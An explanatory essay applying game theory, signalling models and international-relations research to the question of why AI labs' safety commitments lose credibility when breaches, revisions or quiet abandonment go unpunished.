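# How Unenforced AI Safety Commitments Lose Credibility

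## What a safety commitment is and what makes it believable

AI companies make public promises about how they will handle dangerous systems. In September 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. A legislator who believed that promise had less reason to write a pause requirement into law. An engineer with several job offers might have chosen Anthropic because of it. Both had to decide years before anyone could know whether Anthropic would keep it.

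A safety commitment is a public statement by a lab or researcher that they will do, or refrain from doing, something to reduce risk from AI. A counterparty is anyone who acts on a lab's promise, including governments, employees, rival labs, customers, investors and the public. Enforcement means a penalty for breaking the promise, whether through law, contract, or loss of trust or business. Most counterparties have no contract with the lab, so they can usually withhold only their trust and business.

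The most detailed commitments are in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which labs link dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. A lab names the capabilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and states which protections it must have in place before going past that threshold. It tests new models as it develops them and reports the results in a system card, a document released with the model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines such documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider can trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If any of those links is missing, the reader has only a summary of the lab's own judgement. The lab also usually writes the thresholds, runs the tests and can amend the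 framework.

### Breach, revision and quiet abandonment

A breach is conduct that violates a commitment still in force. If a lab promises to test every model before release and then releases one untested, those relying on the promise learn that it did not constrain the lab when keeping it was inconvenient. If the lab faces no consequences, they also learn that breaking such promises carries little penalty.

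A revision changes a commitment's text so that later conduct no longer breaks it. Anthropic made one in February 2026, when it dropped the pause promise from its policy. Observers learn from a revision that the lab's promises last only until it prefers different ones, and they should trust its next promise less. An announced revision is still a better sign than a breach, because the lab took its own text seriously enough to change it and people who relied on the old version can adjust. But a revision made the day before a release that the old text would have forbidden is hard to tell from a breach.

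Quiet abandonment means that a lab stops honouring a commitment, or deletes it, without telling those who relied on it. An unannounced deletion also counts as a revision. Observers do not notice at first, which is presumably why labs do it. Once somebody finds out, outsiders also doubt promises the lab may still be keeping, because they cannot tell which ones those are.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a concession can mark the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side sceptical of any new one. A party that has to give way would therefore rather revise its commitment than breach it. To do so it needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side finds persuasive. A lab with a good reason to revise and a lab with a pretext will publish much the same explanation, so the explanation does little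 to help an observer tell them apart.

### Why a promise can carry information at all

A pessimist would start by treating a promise as cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when false as when true, so listeners need not believe it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when a better-informed sender addresses a receiver whose decision affects them both. The sender can credibly report only a rough range for what it knows, and the ranges get narrower as the two parties' interests get closer.

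Their simplest case can be restated for AI. A lab knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator considers every value equally likely and chooses how strict to be on the same scale, wanting strictness to match danger. The lab wants strictness to be 0.1 lower. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, the lab would understate every figure, so the regulator can't rely on them. The most the lab can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A lab whose model is exactly at 0.7 would like 0.6, which is equally far from both, so labs on either side of the line gain nothing by lying. If the lab wanted strictness to be 0.25 lower instead of 0.1, even this crude message would stop being informative, because practically every lab would say "below".

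A costly signal can do better, because it is an act or statement that is easier for a sincere party than for an insincere one, so observers can tell which they face. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses schooling as an example. Able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Each unit of schooling costs able workers 0.5 and the others 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. After the cost of schooling, an able worker who studies keeps 1.25 and a less able one keeps 0.5, while either would get 1 without studying. Only the able workers therefore study, and the employer can tell the two groups apart even though the schooling in this example teaches them nothing.

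An employer can learn from schooling only because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive it was. Similarly, an AI lab that spends ten million dollars on a safety report has shown little if a careless lab could afford the same report just as easily. Spence was also writing about people who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation. Labs return to the same counterparties with every new model, so their record can provide some of the information that schooling provides about a job applicant.

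### Tying hands and sinking costs

Schelling showed that a party can gain by removing its own options. Suppose a house is worth \$20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay \$16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits \$5,000 if he pays more than \$16,000. He would now lose money by paying more, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take the offer or leave it. Companies value the "right" to be sued for the same reason. Without it, they could not make a binding promise, so nobody would lend to them.

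Schelling also noticed two ways the device can fail, and both apply to AI labs. First, the seller might track down the third party and pay to have the bet cancelled. A lab that can amend its own framework can cancel its commitment without involving anyone else. Second, a party that stakes its reputation needs an audience that knows both the promise and the outcome. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan announced larger aid allotments for countries with sound policies. The announcement was not very plausible because the agency had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received its bonus. Similarly, if a lab promises "substantial" resources for safety but gives no baseline, nobody can check whether it kept the promise.

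Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can try to make itself believed, which are tying its hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands when it arranges to be penalised later if it backs down. The penalty is typically an audience cost, which an audience imposes on a leader or company for retreating from a public commitment. A government sinks costs when it incurs them now, whatever happens later, as when it mobilises troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this distinction with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. Tying hands changes a party's later incentives, while sinking costs only reveals what the party already wanted.

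A lab ties its hands when it publishes a promise to test every model before release, provided that customers or legislators would punish it for skipping a test. If it runs the tests, it avoids the penalty. Anthropic's April 2026 decision about Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, is an example of a sunk cost. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page system card for the model but did not intend to release it to the public because of its hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected partners so that defenders could get ahead. Labs earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and Anthropic cannot later recover the general sales it gave up in those months.

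A cautious regulator might see withholding the model as only partly a costly signal in Spence's sense. A lab that feared lawsuits or a government crackdown might have withheld it too. Within weeks, TIME was describing restricted access as a trend among leading labs, under the headline *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026). Restricting access does little to distinguish one lab from another if they all do it.

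In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, meaning they never send a costly signal and then back down. So when a lab backs down from a public promise, the most likely explanation is that the promise never bound it very tightly and that it expected little or no penalty from its audience for breaking it.

### Sincere promises that stop being attractive

A promise can also fail even if the promiser meant it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a government that does not want houses on a floodplain and would rather not build dams there. People know that the government will protect the houses once they are up, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams. Refusing to build dams was the best policy only until families lived there. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the Nobel Prize (2004) committee identified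 it as the paper's key insight.

A promise to stop at a danger line has the same structure. Suppose being believed is worth 8 to a lab, because it helps the lab hire people and avoid rules, and stopping at the line would set it back 5. Promising and then stopping would leave the lab 3 better off than making no promise, so it promises sincerely. But when it reaches the line, it already has the 8. Stopping would still set it back 5, while breaking the promise would lose it only 2 in trust, so it carries on. If others foresee this, they won't believe the promise, and the lab will gain nothing when it could have gained 3. A penalty above 5 for breaking the promise would have made it believable.

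Advanced AI may make safety commitments harder to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties that seem to apply to companies too. The power shift problem is that penalties that look large today become small compared with what a party could gain once it has the technology. The type shift problem is that the people who made the promise leave or change their minds. Patell and Guest are also pessimistic about using sunk costs to show restraint, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does and so will spend at least as much to look restrained. A lab that privately intends to race has a similar reason to spend money on looking careful.

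The standard way to make a commitment more believable is to make it harder to break, but promisers may not want to. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War cases that states mostly avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into the wrong war more than they value being believed. If labs similarly fear having to pause development when they should not, we should expect their commitments to include escape clauses, which state when a lab may depart from its commitment. An escape clause does not necessarily indicate bad faith, but it makes the commitment less valuable to anyone relying on it.

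### The theory applied to AI labs

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this literature to AI. It sorted signals by four kinds of cost, following Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek had derived the four from Fearon's two kinds of signal by asking whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterward.

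| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that backs down pays | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, following through recovers some of it | Investment in more interpretable models |

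In Quek's experiments on signals between states, all four kinds of costly signal improved credibility when the costs were high, but low costs helped only if they were reducible. This suggests that a lab may gain little credibility by staking a small amount of its reputation on a press release.

CSET's definition of a costly signal is a little narrower than its table. It covers statements or actions for which the sender is penalized if it backs down. This fits tying hands well, but not sunk costs, which are gone whether or not the sender backs down. This matters for labs because money already spent on a testing facility doesn't penalize a lab that later ignores the test results.

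The paper then compared two companies. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received it well. The paper judged the card less effective as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier without comparable safety work. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on a model its customers already used, but the release set off a rush among competitors that overshadowed the system card. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something comparable. The paper classed the lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, but conceded that the gesture may have gone largely unnoticed.

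Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared, so this was unusually direct criticism. It is also an interpretation of two episodes, not a measurement of what regulators or customers came to believe. But the comparison illustrates that counterparties watch everything a lab does, and that a highly visible action can outweigh a careful document. The formal models leave this aside.

Sarita Rosenstock, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) that stated commitments cannot on their own signal ethical intent. Even if the people who draft a company's principles report their intentions honestly, the document can be useless for predicting what the company will do. Everyone wants the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following through. Rosenstock would rather look for general signs of trustworthiness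 than ask how to make commitments credible, which may be the wrong question. Those signs are whether a developer is competent, whether it recognises that others depend on it, and whether that dependence affects its decisions. The best signs are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is fit, whereas harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. For a lab, agreeing to an outside audit seems harder to fake than publishing a statement of principles.

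This objection seems right about statements that nobody can check, but it is less persuasive against specific ones. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and if a lab has written down in advance what it will test and what result will make it stop, outsiders can tell when it has failed. General trustworthiness provides no comparable standard, and Rosenstock grants that most of the available signs of it, such as expert testimony or scores on particular tests, can fail to match actual trustworthiness.

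## How one unpunished breach changes belief in the next promise

An invented example gives a rough idea of how much a single breach should matter. Suppose half of all AI labs are "keepers", which break a promise 10% of the time when they are tempted to, and the other half are "opportunists", which break it 60% of the time. A lab is tempted when keeping its promise would set it back, for instance by delaying a release. A legislator who cannot tell the two kinds apart should give a lab with no record a 65% chance of keeping its next promise under temptation, the average of 90% for keepers and 40% for opportunists.

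Now suppose the lab breaks its first promise. The legislator applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, by comparing how often each kind of lab would have done this. Out of 100 keepers and 100 opportunists, 10 keepers and 60 opportunists would have broken the promise. The chance that this lab is a keeper is therefore 10 in 70, or about 14%, and the chance that it keeps its next promise falls to about 47%. If it breaks that one too, the chance that it is a keeper drops to 1 in 37, and the chance that it keeps its third promise drops to 41%. If it had instead kept its first promise under temptation, the chance that it keeps the next would have risen to about 75%.

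The first breach causes most of the drop in the legislator's confidence here. The second lowers it by only about six points, because she was already fairly sure she was dealing with an opportunist, and because even a known opportunist keeps its word 40% of the time.

A promise that was never tested shouldn't change anyone's belief about the lab that made it. If a lab promises to pause at a danger threshold and none of its models comes near it, the lab will have a perfect record whether it is a keeper or an opportunist. Outsiders often can't tell whether a lab was tempted. If the legislator thinks there was an even chance that it was, a kept promise should raise her belief that the lab is a keeper only to about 69%. She can treat an announced revision in the same way, but she would need to know how much more often opportunists revise their promises than keepers do. If both revise equally often,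 a revision shouldn't change her belief.

### What impunity teaches about the enforcer

The reasoning so far doesn't depend on whether anyone punished the breach. The lack of punishment is evidence about whoever could have imposed a penalty, such as a regulator, a court or the lab's customers. Other labs can see that the breach went unpunished. Suppose the opportunists among them conclude that breaking promises is safe and start breaking theirs 80% of the time.

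| Lab's record under temptation | Belief in its next promise | Belief once opportunists break 80% of promises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% |
| One promise kept | 75% | 68% |
| One breach | 47% | 30% |
| Two breaches | 41% | 22% |

After a lab breaks its word once, belief in its next promise falls from 65% to 30%, and about half of that fall comes from the lack of a penalty. A lab with no record also loses ten points because of another lab's breach, so careful labs have a selfish reason to want rivals punished when they break promises.

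The opportunists should shift more when the enforcer had a real chance to act. Suppose they would break 40% of promises under a strict enforcer and 80% under a lenient one, and start out thinking the two equally likely, which gives the original 60%. If a strict enforcer would punish every breach, one unpunished breach proves that the enforcer is lenient, and the share of promises they break rises to 80%. If a strict enforcer would punish only half of breaches, the share should rise only to 67%. Similarly, when a lab breaks a promise that no law covers, the regulator's silence is weak evidence of how it would treat a breach of the law.

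*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a chain that faces possible competitors one after another. If one enters the market, the chain can start a price war that hurts both of them, or it can accept the newcomer. A regulator facing a series of labs is in much the same position, because punishing a breach takes time and money, and the main benefit is deterring the next lab.

Selten assumed that everyone knows everyone's payoffs and how many rounds there will be. In the last round, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it doesn't fight. The second-to-last competitor can work this out and knows that nothing the chain does now will change the last round, so it enters and the chain tolerates it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the chain never fights anyone. Selten did not think real people would behave like this. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of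 an MIT course, asks what the 101st competitor should do if the chain has already fought the first 100. According to the theory it should enter, but the theory's prediction that the chain won't fight has already been wrong 100 times.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the problem by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. In the regulator's case, suppose a lab gains 0.5 from an unpunished breach and loses 0.5 from a punished one. The last lab will keep its promise only if it thinks the regulator is more likely strict than lenient. With two labs left, a one-in-four chance that the regulator is strict is enough to deter the first of them, and with ten left, about one in a thousand is enough. Such small chances are enough because a lenient regulator has good reason to punish early breaches to appear strict, and the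 labs can foresee this. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, also found that a costly early fight can be rational because of the reputation it creates.

In the same model, a strict enforcer punishes every breach, so the first unpunished breach proves that the labs face a lenient one, and every later lab breaks its promises. Real enforcers sometimes let a breach pass because they lack evidence or legal authority, so a single lapse should be weaker evidence of leniency than it is in the model.

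Kreps and Wilson also noted that deterrence can survive even if every competitor privately knows that the chain store is weak, as long as none of them is sure what the others know. By analogy, labs may all suspect that a regulator won't punish breaches and still keep their commitments, because each thinks the regulator might punish it to deter the rest. A breach that publicly goes unpunished removes the labs' uncertainty about what the others know.

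An enforcer can also lose its reputation through news it doesn't control, such as a budget cut or a resignation letter. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds such news to the chain-store game, so competitors learn a little about the chain's true type every round. If fighting is expensive enough, the chain cannot deter everyone, however patient it is and however many rounds remain, because the news keeps eroding any reputation the chain builds.

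Regulators may also lack an incentive to enforce the rules. In the basic model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), regulators receive funding when people use AI, and enforcement costs them money without affecting that funding. They are therefore always better off not enforcing, however severe the penalties are on paper. This changes when users can see each regulator's record and refuse to use AI overseen by a bad one, provided enforcement is not too expensive. So the public may have to hold lax regulators to account before it can rely on them to punish labs.

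### When an opportunist keeps its word

The 60% and 80% breach rates were assumptions. Such numbers might come from how an opportunist lab weighs a single temptation to break its promise. Breaking it gains the lab g immediately. With probability d, somebody notices, and the lab then pays a fine F and permanently loses a share r of its counterparties' trust.

Suppose being trusted is worth v to the lab each year. A breach that somebody notices then costs it rv next year, rv the year after, and so on. The lab cares less about later years, so it multiplies each further year's loss by another factor of δ, a number between 0 and 1. The sum rδv + rδ²v + … comes to rδv/(1−δ), so the opportunist keeps its word if

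g ≤ d[F + rδv/(1−δ)]

If v is 1, there is no fine, everyone notices every breach and a breach destroys all trust, then a δ of 0.9 makes the right-hand side 9. The lab keeps its promise as long as the gain from breaking it is worth less than nine years of being trusted. If counterparties withdraw only a fifth of their trust, this limit drops to 1.8, and a fine of 7.2 would be needed to restore it to 9. If they withdraw all their trust but δ is 0.5, the limit is only 1. Halving the chance of detection halves the limit in every case, including the part that comes from the fine.

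Opportunists' breach rate is then the share of temptations that exceed their limit. After an unpunished breach, opportunists learn that F or r is smaller than they thought, so their limit falls and they break more promises.

In the Bayesian example, the first breach cut belief from 65% to 47%, a loss of about 27%, which suggests an r of about 0.27. If trust is worth v at the original 65%, and its value rises and falls with belief, a lab with δ at 0.9 will resist a first breach unless it gains more than about 2.5v. The second breach reduces belief much less, so a gain of only about 0.8v makes it worthwhile. This assumes the lab never earns the trust back, but it suggests that a lab that has already broken one promise is more dangerous to rely on, even if its character hasn't changed, because it has less trust left to lose. In practice r could be lower still, since a customer who thinks less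 of a lab may keep buying its model because it is the best one available.

Labs that expect the race to end soon have a low δ, even if they are patient in the ordinary sense, because a reputation is useful only while a lab needs other people's trust. If a lab discounts next year by 5% and sees a 40% chance that someone will have decisively won the race by then, its δ is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. The limit is then about 1.3, compared with 19 for a lab that expects the race to go on indefinitely. A prize for winning would also increase g. If lab leaders mean what they say about transformative AI arriving within a few years, we should expect concern for their reputation to restrain them less than it restrains most companies.

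Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studied a more general version, in which the players' own actions affect whether the game ends for good. Reputation can then be useless even to an extremely patient player whose actions are all visible. Reputation works again if the game is likely enough to continue and the audience acts only on its beliefs about the player's type. Luo had in mind firms that go out of business and regimes that fall. Breaking a promise might help an AI lab win and so shorten the period in which anyone could hold it to account.

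### How long a good record lasts

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) contains the most encouraging theorem. It applies when one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and can see everything that happened before. The opponents must believe there is some chance, however small, that the player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. A patient enough player can then do almost as well as if it really could commit.

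The proof uses a counting argument that Wolitzky sets out. Suppose counterparties will rely on a lab's promise only if they think the lab is at least 80% likely to keep it, and they initially see a 1% chance that the lab never breaks its word. Each time the lab keeps a promise they thought it was less than 80% likely to keep, their estimate that it never breaks its word grows by a factor of at least 1.25. That estimate cannot exceed 100%, so this can happen at most 20 times before they start relying on the lab's promises. If they had started at 10%, it could happen at most ten times.

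A sufficiently patient company can treat those early years as an investment. But keeping 20 promises despite real temptation to break them is a lot for an industry this young, and a lab that expects the race to be over in three years won't make the investment. The theorem also requires that counterparties see what the lab did.

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that when others see only imperfect signs of a player's conduct, the player cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that it would not choose in a single round if its true type were known. They assumed that any signal could follow any action, so no single observation proves cheating, but that a long enough series of signals would reveal a fixed pattern of behaviour. They also assumed that the player's type never changes.

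A good reputation makes cheating less risky, because once a lab has a long record of careful testing, one disappointing safety report barely affects what people think of it. The lab can then cut a test short and lose almost nothing. As Cripps and colleagues explain, many small deviations of this kind add up, and the audience almost surely learns in the end what kind of lab it is dealing with. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's earlier result, which concerns what a patient player can expect to earn, counted from the start of the game, while the later theorem concerns what happens if the game goes on long enough. The theorem doesn't specify how long that is, so a race could easily end before the lab loses its reputation.

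Economists found the result a little surprising, because long-established firms do seem to care about their reputations. Wolitzky describes two explanations. One is that the player's type may change occasionally, as when a company gets new management, so the audience never finishes learning it and the player always has a reason to keep building its reputation. The other is that audiences have short memories. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, trust builds gradually after each betrayal until the audience has forgotten, and then the player betrays the audience again. Both explanations seem plausible for AI labs, whose leaders and critics change jobs often.

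### Pledges with sanctions in an AI race

None of these theorems was about AI. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models safety pledges in a race between two developers for a large prize. Each chooses whether to take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down. In the main example, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

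When the prize is large compared with everything else, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if the risk of disaster is below about 33%, because the extra speed more than makes up for the risk. If only one developer is unsafe, it takes the whole prize, so developers tend to drift into unsafe behaviour whenever the risk is below about 78%. In the model, rules are warranted only between those two figures, where both developers would be better off safe but end up unsafe.

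Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to be safe. The pledge binds only if both sign, and anyone who signs and then cheats may be slowed down as a sanction, either by the other developer or by an outside institution. The model has five strategies:

- pledge, keep the pledge, and punish a partner who cheats
- pledge and keep it, but leave the punishing to others
- pledge and cheat
- refuse to pledge and be unsafe
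- refuse to pledge but be safe anyway

As is usual in evolutionary game theory, the developers tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something at random, rather than calculate the best strategy.

At low risk, most developers openly refused to pledge and raced. In the lower part of the problem range, developers that pledged and punished cheats became dominant. At higher risks, most developers behaved safely without any pledge. Punishing all unsafe behaviour did worse than pledges at low risk because it suppressed gambles that paid off for the developers. Pledges avoided this because developers that refused to sign faced no sanction.

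The results depend on the sanction. In the main example, it cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. When an institution cut speed by only 0.5, the results in the problem range were weaker. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that pledged and cheated survived. Han and colleagues suggested damaging the cheat's public reputation instead.

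Without any sanction, the payoffs imply that a developer would do better by signing and cheating than by honestly refusing to sign, because its rival slows down after a pledge but races after a refusal. An unenforced pledge could therefore be worse than no pledge, because it would reward the developer that cheats at the expense of the rival that believed the pledge.

A sanction does not help much if labs can leave to avoid it. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let players commit and then leave the game without penalty. More players committed, but most left and hardly any cooperated. Rewarding only those who stayed and cooperated produced more cooperation than rewarding everyone who didn't cheat, because the looser rule encouraged players to commit, collect the reward and leave. Still, the looser rule could leave the group better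 off when leaving was worth a lot. A lab that pledges to pause and later drops the pledge in a revision has done something similar. If we want pledges to produce safety, we should probably give labs credit only when they keep them.

Han and colleagues' model leaves out the harm to others that most people worry about. In it, a disaster takes away only the reckless developer's own gains, so its finding that unsafe development is beneficial at a 30% risk of disaster refers to benefits for developers. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, the public would bear most of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Sustaining a slower pace is harder if they can hide what their systems can do.

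### Counterparties with plans of their own

In the Bayesian example, the temptation is always the same size, but real temptations vary. They are largest for the promises that matter most, such as a promise to stop work on a model that would put the lab ahead of everyone. A lab that publishes its test results on time every year has shown that it resists small temptations, but an opportunist with a limit of 1.8 would resist them too.

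Rivals also react to each other more than the simpler race models allow. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play such a race. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it just after their opponent had, and falling behind also seemed to make them more likely to choose it. These two patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than results from a planned test. But they suggest that one lab's breach could lead to another's even if nobody has changed their mind about anyone's character.

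The theorem about patient players has a more serious gap, because it assumes opponents who play only once. A government deals with the same labs for years and plans ahead too. As Wolitzky explains, Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee can fail against such an opponent, even one much less patient than the player building the reputation. Suppose a regulator suspects that a lab is keeping its promises only until the legislature drops a bill. Each promise the lab keeps while the bill is pending is as consistent with that suspicion as with honesty. Even if the regulator kept the bill alive for ten years and the lab kept every promise, the regulator would still have no evidence about what the lab would do without the bill.

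## What studies of states, firms and experiments found about broken promises

How much a broken promise hurts an AI lab depends on whether anyone notices and how much trust they then withdraw. The models don't determine either one. Researchers have studied both in governments, companies and volunteers playing experimental games, and their findings range from lasting distrust to no reaction.

### Audience costs

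Fearon's idea of tying hands works only if an audience punishes leaders for backing down. Historical records are a poor test of whether such audiences exist, because leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid bluffing, so the largest penalties are rarely observed. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments within opinion surveys. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to drive the invaders out and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty also grew the further the president had escalated before backing down.

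Survey respondents read the threat and the retreat within a minute of each other, so they can hardly miss the contradiction. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that ordinary news coverage makes it so obvious. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, add that Tomz did not compare the support a president loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by retreating and 25 by fighting will still retreat. Similarly, a lab may break a promise to pause if its customers would dislike the pause more than the broken promise.

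Snyder and Borghard examined international crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They picked cases where audience costs should have been easy to find, such as those with a clear ultimatum and a show of force, and still found hardly any. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which had the clearest ultimatum, the democratic side backed down and its public did not punish it. Leaders had usually left themselves loopholes, for instance by warning of "grave consequences" without saying what these were or when they would follow. Publics also cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it.

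In an experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, the penalty for backing down was much smaller when the president could point to new information that made it sensible. This is worrying for anyone relying on a frontier safety framework, because a lab can almost always find new information to cite.

Case studies can't count the leaders who stayed quiet because they feared punishment. Snyder and Borghard also had to guess how popular each leader would have been after following through, and they considered only threats that leaders made during a crisis, not commitments made well in advance. Safety commitments are mostly made in advance, and they are usually promises to hold back. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) comes closer to that kind of promise. It argues that if publics value consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and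 then joins it, and it tests this with a survey experiment modelled on Tomz's.

If Snyder and Borghard are right, people may care little whether a lab kept its promise and judge it mainly on whether they agree with what it did. A legislator who favours fast AI development won't punish a lab for dropping a promise to pause, and one who favours a pause would be angry with the lab for continuing even if it had never promised to stop.

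### Whether a retreat affects the next dispute

A state that backs down might also suffer abroad, if rivals conclude that it will back down again. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argued that rivals rarely draw this conclusion. He studied crises among the European powers before the First World War and explained them using the psychological finding that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. They welcome a rival's retreat, so they attribute it to circumstances and don't expect it to happen again.

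In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American leaders in the Cold War judged their opponents' threats. He found that they talked about an opponent's military power and its interests in the dispute, and did not base their predictions on whether it had backed down before.

Both arguments rest on a small number of crises between great powers. Mercer's argument also seems to imply that breaking a safety commitment would hurt the promiser's reputation with people who relied on it. They do not welcome the breach, so on his account they should blame the promiser's character. Mercer thought that states could get a reputation among their allies for being unreliable. A rival lab might be pleased when a competitor breaks a promise and learn nothing from it, but an engineer who took a job because of that promise would remember the breach.

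Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), replied that Press had examined leaders' reasoning too late. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used the opponent's record to estimate how much it cares about the dispute, so they discuss its interests without mentioning the record. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain would not use force because it had been making deals over its colonies since Suez, but a study that began with the invasion would miss this.

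Researchers tested whether backing down invites new challenges, using 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having backed down if it gave in without using force, and they controlled for military strength, distance, alliances and how many disputes the country usually got into. A country that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not backed down for ten years. When they left out challenges from the country that had won the concession, the increase was only about 60%, so other countries learned from the retreat too, but less. The higher risk persisted even after the country changed leaders.

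Most pairs of countries have no dispute in a given year, so even a doubled risk can be small. The study also can't rule out that states back down because of some lasting weakness that rivals can see for themselves. A sceptic replied in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but this doesn't mean the United States has to intervene in one country to be able to coerce another.

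Alliances are a better guide to broken promises than threats are, because backing down from a threat is different from breaking a promise. In *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), Douglas Gibler found that leaders who had failed to honour alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances. Gibler tied reputation to the leader, whereas Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that it stayed with the country. This difference matters for labs whose chief executives might hope to start afresh. However, wars seldom test alliances, so Gibler had relatively few violations to study, and states choose allies for many reasons besides reliability.

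In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue that a past violation is a useful signal only if it separates reliable allies from unreliable ones, which is much the same point as the example of keepers and opportunists. A lab that broke a promise because a court ordered it to should therefore lose much less trust than one that broke a promise to release a model a week earlier.

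### Easy promises and separate reputations

A good record of compliance can also be misleading, because the promises may have required little. By the 1990s several scholars had noticed that states complied with most of their treaties despite weak penalties, and had concluded that penalties mattered little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), argued that many of these treaties had required little change in behavior. They called a treaty deep if it made states behave very differently than they would have without it. Deep treaties give states more reason to cheat and so need larger penalties. States that can't agree on penalties will tend to sign shallow treaties and comply with them.

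Suppose ten labs each plan to test their next model for ten weeks. If they all pledge to test for at least eight weeks, compliance is perfect but nobody does any extra testing. If they all pledge twenty weeks and only six keep the pledge, while the other four test for ten weeks as planned, compliance is 60% but the pledge has produced 60 extra weeks of testing. Compliance scores for AI companies have the same problem, because a company can raise its score by promising less.

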